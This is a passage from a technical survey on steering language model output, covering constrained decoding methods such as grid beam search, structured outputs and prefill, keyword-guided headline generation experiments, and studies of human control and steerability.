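| 10 | 110 | 10,240 | 10 |

At each step, dynamic beam allocation collects the best next tokens overall, as ordinary beam search does. For every partial text, it adds the single best next token and every required token that may come next. It then groups these candidates by the number of requirements met and divides the ten places in the beam roughly evenly among the groups. If a group has too few candidates, its spare places go to neighbouring groups. If it abandons a phrase halfway, it marks the phrase's tokens as missing again.

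On a 2017 graphics processor, the method took about 0.6 seconds per sentence, roughly three times as long as unconstrained translation, regardless of how many words the user required. At the same running time, it scored higher than grid beam search (26.7 BLEU against 25.6). But a fixed beam can become too crowded. With only five places and four unrelated required words, the translations scored lower than those with no required words.

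### Common words first

*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) analyses a side effect of sorting hypotheses by the number of requirements met. Two hypotheses in the same cell have met the same number of requirements, but not necessarily the same ones. A hypothesis that has used a common word will usually be more probable so far than one that has used a rare word, even if it must still include the rare word later. Common required words therefore tend to appear early in the sentence and rare ones late. The automaton doesn't have this bias, because it only compares hypotheses that have met exactly the same requirements.

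Papay and Klinger's remedy, fair grid beam search, keeps the grid but changes how hypotheses compete. It ranks each hypothesis h by

ln P(h) − C(h),

where ln is the natural logarithm and C(h) estimates the cost of the required tokens still missing. Each missing token adds −ln of its average probability, so a rare token costs more.

Suppose the user requires "people" and "typhoid", whose average probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001. One hypothesis contains "people" and has a probability of 0.02, and another contains "typhoid" and has a probability of 0.001. Grid beam search ranks the first higher. The fair version in effect multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the average probability of the word it still lacks. This gives 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002 for the first and 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The program estimates the averages from probabilities it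 has already computed while generating, so the first text in a series has to use the ordinary method.

In their first experiment, Papay and Klinger drew 1,000 sets of five common English words and made a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, write a one-sentence story containing each set. The prompt did not mention the words, so only the decoding procedure enforced them. The table gives the correlation between a word's frequency and its position among the five, and a negative value means that frequent words came earlier. The third column compares the probability of a typical text with that of one from grid beam search.

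| Method | Correlation | Relative probability of the text | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid beam search | −0.10 | 1 | 21.2 |
| Fair grid beam search | 0.03 (not significant) | 1.4 | 22.0 |
| Automaton | 0.02 (not significant) | 11 | 46.6 |

The second experiment used 400 sets of related concepts from the standard CommonGen test and a larger model, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. The bias was stronger here, with a correlation of −0.28 for grid beam search and −0.06 for the fair version. Texts from the fair version were typically at least 2.7 times as probable as those from grid beam search. Papay and Klinger left the automaton out of this experiment because it would have needed too many states.

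The bias matters because the words users most want to require, such as technical terms and names, are often rare. The experiments measured word order and probability, but nobody judged whether the sentences read better. Hiding the required words from the model also makes the task harder than usual. In preliminary tests, mentioning the words in the prompt changed their average probabilities so much that the fair version became erratic.

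### Gains and awkward sentences

Hokamp and Liu tested grid beam search with a simulated user. In each round, the program chose up to three consecutive words from the reference translation that were missing from the draft, and required them in the next version. After three rounds, the BLEU score rose from 18.4 to 43.9 for English to German, from 28.1 to 45.5 for English to French, and from 15.4 to 35.9 for English to Portuguese.

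As with QuickEdit, part of this gain comes from the simulated user's hints about the reference. But the required words also improved the text around them. In one German sentence about an anti-smoking activist, the program required "Ebenso setzte er" and "gegen das Rauchen". The model added "sich" and "ein" in the right places to complete the verb "sich einsetzen" (to campaign). The first draft also had a plural verb with a singular subject, and requiring "nahm" corrected the error.

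In a second experiment, which needed no user, Hokamp and Liu extracted a list of technical terms from a software company's past translations and required the matching terms to appear in new sentences. To check whether placement mattered, they also inserted the same terms into the ordinary translation, either at random positions or at the start.

| BLEU | No terms | Terms at random positions | Terms at the start | Grid beam search |
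|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 26.17 | 25.18 | 26.44 | 27.99 |
| English to French | 32.45 | 31.48 | 34.51 | 35.05 |
| English to Portuguese | 15.41 | 18.26 | 20.43 | 29.15 |

Grid beam search did best in all three languages. In French, however, simply putting the terms at the start of the sentence produced about four fifths of the same gain, though it wouldn't improve the translation for a reader. BLEU scores rise when the right words are present, even if the sentence is ungrammatical. The Portuguese result is more convincing, because good placement accounts for most of the gain. The Portuguese model's training data was very different from the software texts, so the list of terms could help it more.

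Post and Vilar had less success when they generated the required phrases automatically. Neither phrases from a table of likely translations nor a dictionary of names built from film subtitles helped. The dictionary contained too many errors, and a hard constraint forces wrong entries into the text along with right ones.

Requiring a word that doesn't suit the sentence can distort the translation. In one example, the German source said that someone was reported to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin. When the program required "is thought to" or "participant", the model used it naturally. When the program required "weak", which has no counterpart in the source, the result was "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin."

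### Languages with many word forms

Grid beam search forces the output to include the user's phrases exactly as supplied. This is often harmless in English, but a Czech noun changes its ending according to its role in the sentence. A term list normally gives only the basic form, so the output can contain the right word with the wrong ending.

*End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (Jon, Aires and colleagues, 2021) tested this on English-to-Czech translations of European Parliament debates, with terms from a Czech government database. The test used a later version of beam search with required phrases. The reference translation used the same form of the term as the database in some sentences and a different form in the rest.

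| Reference's form of the term | Terms required? | BLEU | Term present in the reference's form | Term present in any form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as database | No | 36.4 | 69.3% | 79.7% |
| Same as database | Yes | 35.7 | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Different | No | 36.4 | 63.1% | 81.3% |
| Different | Yes | 30.6 | 26.0% | 94.7% |

When the terms were required, almost all of them appeared in the text. But where the sentence needed a different ending from the database form, the share of terms that matched the reference's form fell from 63% to 26%, and the overall score fell by almost six points. The score did not improve even where the database form was right.

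Jon and colleagues use a soft constraint, in which they append the terms to the source sentence and train the model to use them. One version learned to copy the terms exactly as given. When the researchers examined 100 of its outputs that lacked the reference's form of the term, the term had a wrong ending in 46. A second version received every term in its dictionary form during training and learned to choose the ending itself. In a similar sample of 100 outputs, none had a wrong ending, and 92 were correct translations that used a different form from the reference.

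Although nothing forced the second version to use the terms, about 96% of them appeared in some form. The hard constraint achieved the same figure with a model trained on less data. For Czech, then, the soft method was almost as reliable and avoided the bad grammar. Its translations were not significantly better overall, as measured by BLEU, than those made without terms.

A hard constraint can also accept several forms of a word. In their CommonGen experiment, Papay and Klinger let any of "run", "runs", "ran" or "running" satisfy the requirement for "run", and the search chose among them. This requires a complete list of forms for each word and a larger automaton to track them.

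### A correct name in a false sentence

A hard constraint guarantees only that the phrase appears, not that the sentence around it is true. Suppose a source document reads: "The new clinic opens on Monday. Dr Ana Silva, who ran the old clinic until it closed, will give a speech." A first summary leaves out the doctor, so the user requires "Dr Ana Silva". The system might then produce:

> The new clinic, run by Dr Ana Silva, opens on Monday.

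The required name appears and is spelled correctly, but the claim is false, so the constraint has replaced an omission with an error. This can happen because the search favors probable sentences that contain the name, and notices about clinics often name the person in charge. A user who checks only that the name is there will miss the error.

Models make errors of this kind even without constraints. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was given a few facts about a man named Frank Lino, including the caption "FBI surveillance photo". The model got his name and date of birth right but called him a criminal defense attorney, which the facts did not support. In another example, the source says US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the vaccine was rejected that year. Requiring "Frank Lino", or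 "Ebola" and "2019", would not have prevented either error, because the outputs already contained those words.

A longer phrase leaves less room for error. Requiring "Dr Ana Silva will give a speech" specifies what the doctor will do as well as the name. But the model could still write "It is not true that" before the phrase, or give the wrong day for the speech. A user who requires the whole sentence doesn't need the model to write it.

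The model's probabilities are not a reliable warning either. Post and Vilar forced the false word "Hamburg" into the sentence about the member from Berlin, and the model replaced one city with the other. The table shows the average log probability per word, where numbers closer to zero mean more probable text.

| Required word or phrase | Resulting description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | high-ranking member from Berlin | −0.217 |
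| participant | high-ranking participant from Berlin | −0.766 |
| Hamburg | high-ranking member from Hamburg | −1.165 |
| powerful | powerful member from Berlin | −1.360 |

The translation with the wrong city scored better than the one with "powerful", a loose but defensible translation of "high-ranking". A program that filtered out low-scoring sentences would have rejected the loose translation before the one with the wrong city. More generally, Post and Vilar found that requiring words from a human translation lowered the model's score even when it raised BLEU.

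### What current chat models allow

Most people who use a chat model can't change its decoding procedure, but they can ask it to include a phrase, which is a soft constraint. Papay and Klinger consider this adequate when the model understands language well, the instruction is easy to follow and an occasional failure is acceptable. Unlike grid beam search, an instruction lets the user explain what the phrase is for, as in "Mention Dr Ana Silva, who will give a speech but does not run the new clinic."

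A developer can enforce a request for a phrase by having a program check each reply and ask again if the phrase is missing. If a fraction p of the model's replies include the phrase, this takes 1/p attempts on average, or about 1.05 when p is 95%. Every accepted reply contains the phrase but can still be false.

Developers can also restrict the format of a reply by supplying a schema, which describes the labelled fields that the reply must contain, usually in a text format called JSON. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs* document this option. Anthropic introduced it as a public beta and made it generally available in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Prompting alone is less dependable. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, even careful prompts can lead to missing fields and invalid JSON.

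A common way to enforce a format is to block tokens that would break it. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains, a program checks every possible next token against the rules and sets the probability of each invalid one to zero. It then rescales the others so that they add up to one:

new probability of a valid token = old probability ÷ total probability of all valid tokens.

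If the model gives "close" a probability of 0.5, "open" 0.4 and "move" 0.1, but the schema allows only "open" and "move", their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2.

This method suits a field with a fixed set of permitted values. If a developer lists "Riverside Clinic" as the only permitted value, the name will always appear exactly as written. The method is much less suitable for placing a phrase somewhere in a paragraph. OpenAI lets developers specify a pattern that text must match, and its example is a username that has to begin with "@". In principle, a pattern could require text to contain "on Monday". But almost every next token would be valid, since the phrase could always come later. The program would only stop the model from ending the text without the phrase, while grid beam search tries the phrase at each position and compares the results.

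Some researchers have found that format restrictions make answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that their comparisons also changed the prompt or the expected format. When both were held constant, restricted decoding matched or outperformed unrestricted decoding on reasoning tests, with gains of up to 17.4%. The most consistent gains came from rules that excluded invalid answers. Rules that prescribed reasoning steps helped only when those steps were good.

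OpenAI's guide warns that structured outputs can contain mistakes even when the format is valid, and that the model may invent content if the input is unrelated to the schema. Every field in the schema is compulsory, so a field for the clinic's director may lead the model to supply a name even when the source has none. The guide suggests allowing an empty value. It also notes that the reply may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches the length limit before it finishes.

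A field's label can affect its content. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the model writes the label first, so the value depends partly on the label. For example, a field called "reason_for_closure" may prompt the model to describe a closure where "reason_for_change" would not.

The third option is to write the opening of the model's reply, which developers call prefill. It works like the prefix in interactive translation, but it has become less widely available. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play.

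Anthropic's newer models reject such prefilled openings. The software company Agno noted the change for Claude 4.6 and later models in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). For the current model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that a prefilled reply returns an error. It tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead, which is the standing text the model receives before a conversation. Developers can therefore only ask for a particular opening, which the interface used to enforce. Structured outputs are still available for Claude Fable 5.2, except to organisations that manage their own encryption keys.

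People who run an open-weight model on their own computers have full control of decoding. They can write the opening of a reply, block tokens or use grid beam search. Papay and Klinger have released their fair version of grid beam search as free software. The search can be slow, though, and both versions took about three and a half minutes per text in their CommonGen experiment.

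## Choosing keywords for news headlines

A keyword is one of the simplest soft constraints. The user picks a word, and the program asks the model to include it in the text. Headlines are a natural place to try this because the writer must choose one angle from an article that offers several. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, describes headline generation as the dominant use of AI in the industry and lists the Associated Press, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* among its users.

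The fullest experiment on keywords, *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023), was run in July 2022 on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model released before ChatGPT. Its results are a poor guide to how well current models write, but its design is still useful because it compares people alone, the model alone and three mixtures of the two on the same articles.

### The headline experiment

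Ding and colleagues hired 40 freelancers with experience in journalism, editing or writing, and randomly assigned ten to each of four conditions. Everyone wrote headlines for the same 20 Yahoo News articles, on world politics, COVID-19, climate change and science.

- **Manual:** the participant wrote the headline without AI help.
- **Selection:** the model wrote three headlines and the participant picked one.
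- **Keywords plus selection:** the model listed five keywords or key phrases from the article, and the participant chose one or more. The model then wrote three headlines that were meant to include them, and the participant picked one.
- **Keywords, selection and post-editing:** as above, but the participant could also edit the chosen headline.

Participants couldn't type their own keywords. They could only choose which of the topics the model had found it should stress, so if the model had missed an article's main point, they couldn't add it. They also couldn't try a different keyword after seeing the headlines. One participant called the keywords "the weakest part of the system", and the researchers noticed that vague or badly chosen keywords led to worse headlines.

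Twenty other freelancers, all experienced in reviewing or editing headlines, then judged the results. For each article, an evaluator ranked six headlines from 1 (best) to 6 (worst): one from each condition, the published original, and one that the model wrote without human input. The criteria were taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth. Each row of the table covers about 400 rankings.

| Headline | Mean rank (lower is better) | Times ranked first | Times ranked last |
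|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3.8 | 56 | 98 |
| Selection | 3.7 | 56 | 75 |
| Keywords plus selection | 3.4 | 71 | 58 |
| Keywords, selection and post-editing | 3.4 | 70 | 58 |
| Original | 3.2 | 87 | 38 |
| Model alone | 3.2 | 70 | 37 |

The model alone and both keyword conditions ranked significantly better than the manual and selection conditions. The originals ranked significantly better than all four human conditions, but only narrowly so for the two keyword conditions (p = 0.028 and p = 0.048). Those two results would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for the 15 possible pairs among six kinds of headline. The model alone did not differ significantly from the originals or from either keyword condition. Post-editing made no significant difference, and neither did selection compared with writing by hand.

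Selection surprisingly did worse than the model alone. The same model wrote the headlines in both conditions, and picking the best of three should help, or at least do no harm. The participants' taste may have differed from the evaluators'. The result may also be due to chance, because the model-alone condition contained only 20 headlines, one per article, which the evaluators ranked repeatedly, while each human condition contained 200. The researchers had set the model to vary its output, so another 20 headlines might have ranked higher or lower.

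It is also unclear how much the participants' choice of keywords contributed. Keywords improved the mean rank by 0.3 compared with selection alone, but the model may have written better headlines just because the prompt named some key terms, which a program can also supply. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), a method for generating biomedical abstracts, automatically extracts key phrases, keeps those that match a standard medical vocabulary, and puts the five or ten most central ones into the prompt. A fifth group in the headline experiment, with keywords picked at random from the model's list, would have shown whether human choice mattered.

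### Time spent and changes made

The next table gives the average time in minutes for all 20 articles.

| Condition | Reading | Writing headlines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 28.5 | 37.5 | 66.0 |
| Selection | 45.4 | 10.7 | 56.1 |
| Keywords plus selection | 33.3 | 14.0 | 47.3 |
| Keywords, selection and post-editing | 22.7 | 32.7 | 55.4 |

Only the differences in writing time were statistically significant. Choosing keywords and a headline took 42 seconds per article, compared with 112 seconds for writing one by hand. But total time varied so much from person to person that the experiment can't show that any method saved time overall.

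Allowing edits more than doubled the writing time, and the mean rank stayed at 3.4. Nine of the ten participants who could edit did so, changing 8.5 of their 20 headlines on average. Most of the changes were small. One participant softened "ruining the environment" to "contributing to climate change". Another, editing a headline about unvaccinated soldiers, replaced "expulsion" with "penalties" and corrected "second change" to "second chance".

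Some edits made headlines worse. In a headline about a wildfire, one participant changed "Forest Service employees made several mistakes" to "Forest Service mistakes", which left the sentence without a main verb. In a headline about mapping the seafloor, another changed "New technologies crucial for completion" to "New technologies crucial for climate change". This adds a popular topic, but the literal wording suggests that climate change needs the technologies.

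Ding and colleagues suggest building common kinds of edit into future systems. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a similar approach to sensational wording. While the model writes, one helper model steers it away from clickbait and another steers it towards engaging language. Adjusting the weight of each helper makes the headline closer to a neutral paraphrase or livelier. An editor could use these weights to tone down "ruining the environment" without retyping it, although they would not have caught "second change".

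### Did keywords change trust or the feeling of control?

After the task, participants rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The control statement was "I could influence the final headlines for the news articles", and the trust statement was "I trusted that the system would help me create high-quality headlines".

| Mean rating | Manual | Selection | Keywords plus selection | Keywords, selection and post-editing |
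|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Trust | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

None of the differences was significant, but with ten people per condition, only a large effect would have reached significance. The average control rating was 0.5 points higher with keywords than with selection alone. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to +1.5, so the data are compatible with a small loss of control, no effect, or a large gain.

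The questions were also weak. As Ding and colleagues acknowledge, people in every condition could influence the headline to some extent, so the control statement hardly separates someone who wrote every word from someone who picked one headline out of three. The trust statement got its highest rating, 3.9, from the ten people in the manual group, whose "system" was a text box with no AI help, so that rating doesn't measure trust in a language model.

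Each person also tried only one condition and had nothing to compare it with. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), a newer study, avoids this by having all 16 participants revise short texts both by typing instructions and by moving sliders. To make the sliders, the system generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways they differ, and labels them with words such as "Formality" or "Urgency". The sliders act on the network's activations, so this isn't steering by text in the sense used here, but the user is in a similar position to someone choosing from the model's list of keywords.

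Participants took 3.2 minutes per task with sliders and 5.7 when typing, and all 16 found the sliders less mentally demanding. But only nine felt more in control with the sliders, while seven did when typing. They split eight to eight on which they would use for their own writing. People who preferred typing liked explaining exactly what they wanted. The researchers had told participants to rely on the sliders during the slider half of the study, which probably reduced their sense of control.

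A list of options can still help people who don't know what to ask for. All 16 participants in Mallavarapu and Gu's study said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. No one rated the finished texts blind, so it is not known whether the sliders improved them. Steering a model's internals can make it less accurate. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tested this on summaries and found that strong steering consistently caused repetition and invented facts. Prompting alone preserved quality but gave weaker control.

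### Why people want the final say

Cheng and colleagues interviewed 16 people about mock-ups of summarization tools. Their answers help explain why control matters to users even when it doesn't improve a ranking. Most wanted at least to proofread the machine's text. Some said this was a professional habit, and one said that people are always responsible for overseeing what a computer does.

How much control participants wanted depended on the document. Before the interviews, each person had summarised two Reddit posts, two news articles and two US government bills. One participant wanted more control over the bills because that task was more serious, while another would accept a looser summary of a Reddit post. Several felt that using the machine's text unedited or only lightly proofread would be a kind of plagiarism.

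People liked selecting from three summaries because it took little work, but one said that if all three were poor, it meant "picking the least bad one". Another felt less mentally invested when choosing a summary than when writing one, and took less care over the wording. The selection group in the headline experiment may have behaved the same way, which would fit its poor ranking, but nobody measured the participants' attention.

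Some participants expected post-editing to save a lot of time, but others thought rewriting the text in their own style would take as long as starting from scratch. Suggestions that appeared while participants were writing distracted them, and one participant feared that the machine would build on a weak first sentence.

Trust depended partly on whether people could check the result. One participant would probably not use such a tool for a long text on an unfamiliar subject, because they couldn't tell whether the summary was right. Others wanted to see which parts of the article the summary drew on, or how closely it matched the source. Cheng and colleagues recommend that every system, whatever other controls it has, let users edit the text after it is generated and give them enough context to judge it.

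### Is human control needed?

Ding and colleagues' rankings don't support their conclusion that human control is needed to fix undesirable output from the model. No group of participants did better than the model alone, and two groups did significantly worse. The researchers point out that the model's headlines sometimes came last. This happened in 37 of 399 rankings (9%), but the published originals came last 38 times, and one of the six headlines in a ranking normally has to come last even if all of them are accurate.

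A rank also mixes accuracy with style, so readers can't tell from ranks alone which headlines contain factual errors. For an article about the Army National Guard, one evaluator ranked a manual headline last partly because it got the organisation's name wrong. The same evaluator ranked the model's own headline first, the original fourth because it was too long, and a post-edited headline fifth because it stressed a side issue.

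The mean rank would also fail to reveal a rare but serious mistake. If one in fifty of the model's headlines were false and evaluators moved each of those from an average position to last place, the mean would worsen by less than 0.06. Ding and colleagues say that a count of errors by type and severity would be valuable. In a later summary in *Advancing GUI for Generative AI*, Ding (2024) nevertheless states that the model's flaws required human oversight "to correct inaccuracies", although the experiment had not counted inaccuracies.

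The researchers also argue that the best headline varies with the audience and that people are responsible for what they publish. These arguments don't depend on the rankings. They are good reasons to keep an editor involved, but they don't show that the editor will make the text more accurate.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) checked 41,331 news summaries from the AI tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet for errors. A language model split each summary into sentences and compared them with the source article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor refuted the remaining 14.7%. Most problems came from loose wording or added background, and few from outright invention.

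Nobody steered these summaries, but the figures indicate how careful an editor would have to be. By the error-rate formula, an editor who corrects half of the contradicted sentences lowers the error rate only if they introduce errors into fewer than about one in eighty of the other sentences. If unverifiable sentences also count as errors, the limit is about one in ten.

Studies of people at work suggest that they let some errors through. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned news articles into short videos. A tool built on GPT-4 let them choose a storyline and then accept, regenerate or edit the suggested characters and script. The students typically rewrote about half of each script but still accepted meaningless phrases and overly positive language. Experienced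 television journalists did the same in a smaller trial. Wang and colleagues explain that the journalists knew their trade but were new to making such videos, so they deferred to the AI as the expert. An editor who reviewed the videos each week was essential for catching errors. This supports human control more directly than the headline rankings do, but the control came partly from the editor, not only from the person steering the tool.

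*Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (Momeni and Hoeber, 2026) counted the corrections that users made. In two sessions a week apart, 36 students researched an unfamiliar topic, security problems in internet routing. Half wrote their own notes. For the other half, GPT-4o-mini summarized their saved sources in bullet points, and the students could correct these summaries or run them through an automatic fact-check. The system saved each correction and reapplied it whenever it rewrote a summary, so new machine text would not undo the user's work, a problem that some of the people interviewed by Cheng and colleagues had feared.

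Students with AI summaries corrected an average of 2.9 bullets in the first session and 5.4 in the second. About two fifths of these corrections addressed factual errors, some of which the students may have introduced themselves. Momeni and Hoeber did not count the errors that remained, so the share that students caught is unknown.

At the end, the students wrote down what they had learned, with their notes or summaries still on the screen. Those who had corrected AI summaries described more concepts accurately than those who had written their own notes (10.6 on average, against 8.1) but made fewer connections between the concepts (2.7 against 4.5). They also felt they had learned more, but their certainty about the topic grew less.

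## Testing whether users can get the text or answer they want

The rankings in the headline experiment showed which headlines evaluators preferred, but not whether participants had got the headlines they wanted. A text may disappoint a user because the model can't write a better one, or because the user can't find the words that would produce one. Improving the model's writing solves only the first problem.

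### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two problems with a formula. Suppose a user gives every possible text a score for how well it serves their purpose. The shortfall in the text they end up with has two parts:

best possible text − text the user gets = (best possible text − best text the model can produce) + (best text the model can produce − text the user gets).

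The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. If a perfect clinic notice would score 10, the model's best notice would score 9, and the user gets one that scores 6, then the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 3.

A system with a small steerability gap can still be bad. A program that always prints the same notice has no steerability gap, because every user gets the best text it can produce. A language model can technically produce almost any text, since softmax gives every token some probability, so the practical question is whether a reasonable prompt makes the text likely.

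To measure the steerability gap, researchers need to know the user's goal and be sure that the model can reach it. Vafa and colleagues meet both conditions by having the model write the goal itself:

1. The researchers prompt a model and save its output as the goal.
2. A participant sees the goal and tries to make the same model reproduce it.
3. Other people judge how close the participant came.

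The model has already produced the goal once, so the producibility gap is zero. Any remaining distance is the steerability gap.

### Reproducing a headline

In the language-model part of the study, five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone. Participants saw both versions and had five attempts to get the same model to turn the original headline into the rewritten one, which was their goal. They couldn't use words that appeared only in the goal, because that would have let them dictate it. 62 people worked towards 118 goals, and 70 others supplied 2,030 ratings.

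One original headline was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night", and the goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The table shows what one participant added to the instructions in each attempt.

| Attempt | What the participant added | Resulting headline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound scientific and sceptical; present the artist's work as new | Recent Analysis Suggests Novel Patterns in Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination |
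| 2 | Make the first half more artistic; mention a parent and child, and a high-pitched voice | High Notes of Heredity: A Scientific Investigation… |
| 3 | Be less scientific, more like a journal title | The High Notes of a Legacy: How Gandolfini's Heir Reimagines the Family Opus |
| 4 | Use less fancy words | The Sopranos' Echo: How a Son's High Notes Carry His Father's Legacy |
| 5 | Give the artist's name and surname | A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character |

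The first attempt was arguably the closest to the goal. The user presumably meant "high-pitched voice" as a hint at the forbidden word "Sopranos", but the model wrote about high notes. It used "Sopranos" in the fourth attempt and dropped it in the fifth. The request to be less scientific also moved the text away from the goal's "Critical Analysis".

This participant's difficulties were typical. Raters said they would be very satisfied with only about 17% of the headlines, and the average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). They judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, about the rate expected if the extra attempts had made no difference.

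Participants could not use words from the goal, which makes the task harder than ordinary use. Outside the experiment, someone who wanted "Sopranos" in a headline could ask for the word or set it as a hard constraint. The result therefore shows how hard it is to steer by description, but is only weak evidence about steering with exact phrases. The raters also judged resemblance, so an accurate, well-written headline could still score badly. Even the researchers' own prompt might produce different wording on a second run, and having raters score such reruns would show how close a participant could reasonably be expected to get.

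The larger part of the study tested ten image generators. Raters were dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts, and the fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases. Much of the improvement came from having several tries. When a language model rewrote participants' first prompts without seeing the goal or any images, its best attempt achieved 52% of the improvement people achieved with the same number of tries.

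### Getting an answer from a chatbot

Multiple-choice questions have correct answers, so scoring them doesn't require judging how closely a text resembles a goal. Lee and colleagues used such questions in 2022 to test four models that predate ChatGPT. They recruited 342 people and used 30 questions on five subjects from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. Each person answered half of their questions alone and half with one of the models. The model received only what the person typed, so people had to decide how to phrase the question.

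| Model | Accuracy with the model's help | Queries per question | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Davinci | 48% | 2.7 | 3.5 |

People working with TextDavinci were more accurate on global facts, college chemistry and miscellaneous questions, but not on nutrition or US foreign policy. The comparison seems to be with the model answering alone, because people did better with TextDavinci than without help in all five subjects. On US foreign policy, both TextDavinci and Davinci were more accurate alone than with a person.

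A model's accuracy on its own also did not reliably predict how much it would help users. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate model alone but tied with TextDavinci as the best assistant. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may use a model to look up relevant information instead of asking it for the answer.

The differences between models may partly reflect who used them. In a further analysis, Lee and colleagues found signs that some groups of participants were better at the questions than others. In the same analysis, using a model was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points.

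Small changes in wording could change the answer. The researchers showed participants an example question that asked for another name for the camelopard. The prompt "Another name for the camelopard is" produced "camel-cat", while a prompt that first listed the four possible answers produced the correct one, "giraffe". As the quiz went on, participants phrased fewer prompts as questions and included the answer options more often.

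People did not always notice when a model failed to help. In a separate experiment with crossword puzzles, users rated TextDavinci the most helpful model, but it significantly improved the accuracy of their letters in only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it in another.

In *ChatBench*, a larger study with newer models, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) asked 650 people to answer MMLU questions with GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. They also gave each model the full question and its answer options 50 times. The table shows the accuracy for GPT-4o when people could consult it straight away.

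| Subject | Person alone | Person with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 70% | 85% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% |

GPT-4o helped people significantly in four of the five subjects, all except moral scenarios, but in those four subjects people using it were significantly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. In physics, the error rate was 16% for people using GPT-4o and 3% for GPT-4o alone.

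To find out why, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 trials but that people using it got wrong. Another copy of GPT-4o classified the more than 300 conversations in which this happened. The model had given the correct answer in 36% of them, so the person had under-relied on it by overlooking or rejecting that answer. It had given a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%.

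In 69% of these conversations, the person's first substantive message was not a close rewording of the original question. People often asked a related but ambiguous question, for example by leaving out a fact needed to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, which probably made this more common, but they argue that people with a question of their own usually have nothing to paste.

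In some conversations, people also reached the right answer to a question that the model alone had got wrong more than 90% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the correct answer, so the person's wording or follow-up questions may have helped. In others, people chose the right answer even though the model never gave it, especially with the weaker Llama. As a result, GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 percentage points when the models worked alone to 9 when people consulted them straight away.

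Half of the participants answered each question themselves before consulting the model. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If we treat the person's first answer as the draft in the earlier error formula, d is 0.54 and f is 0.10. At those rates, consulting the model reduces errors for anyone who first answers more than about 16% of the questions wrong.

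### Sliders for vague instructions

Some goals are hard to put into words because they are a matter of degree. A request for a "friendlier" email doesn't specify how much friendlier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, address this with Malleable Prompting, a technique that turns preferences in a prompt into on-screen controls. In "Write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", for example, "funny" becomes a slider and "3" a number that the user can raise or lower.

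Menus and number controls simply replace words in the prompt. Sliders and on/off switches work during decoding. At each step, the program calculates the next-token probabilities with and without the phrase that expresses the preference. The difference is the phrase's effect, and the slider multiplies it:

score of a token = ln P(without phrase) + λ × [ln P(with phrase) − ln P(without phrase)].

Here λ is the slider setting, and both probabilities depend on the task and the text so far. The program turns the scores back into probabilities that add up to one. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 the result is the same as with an ordinary prompt. A slider can set λ as high as 3, while a switch sets it to 0 or 1. With several controls, the program adds up their effects.

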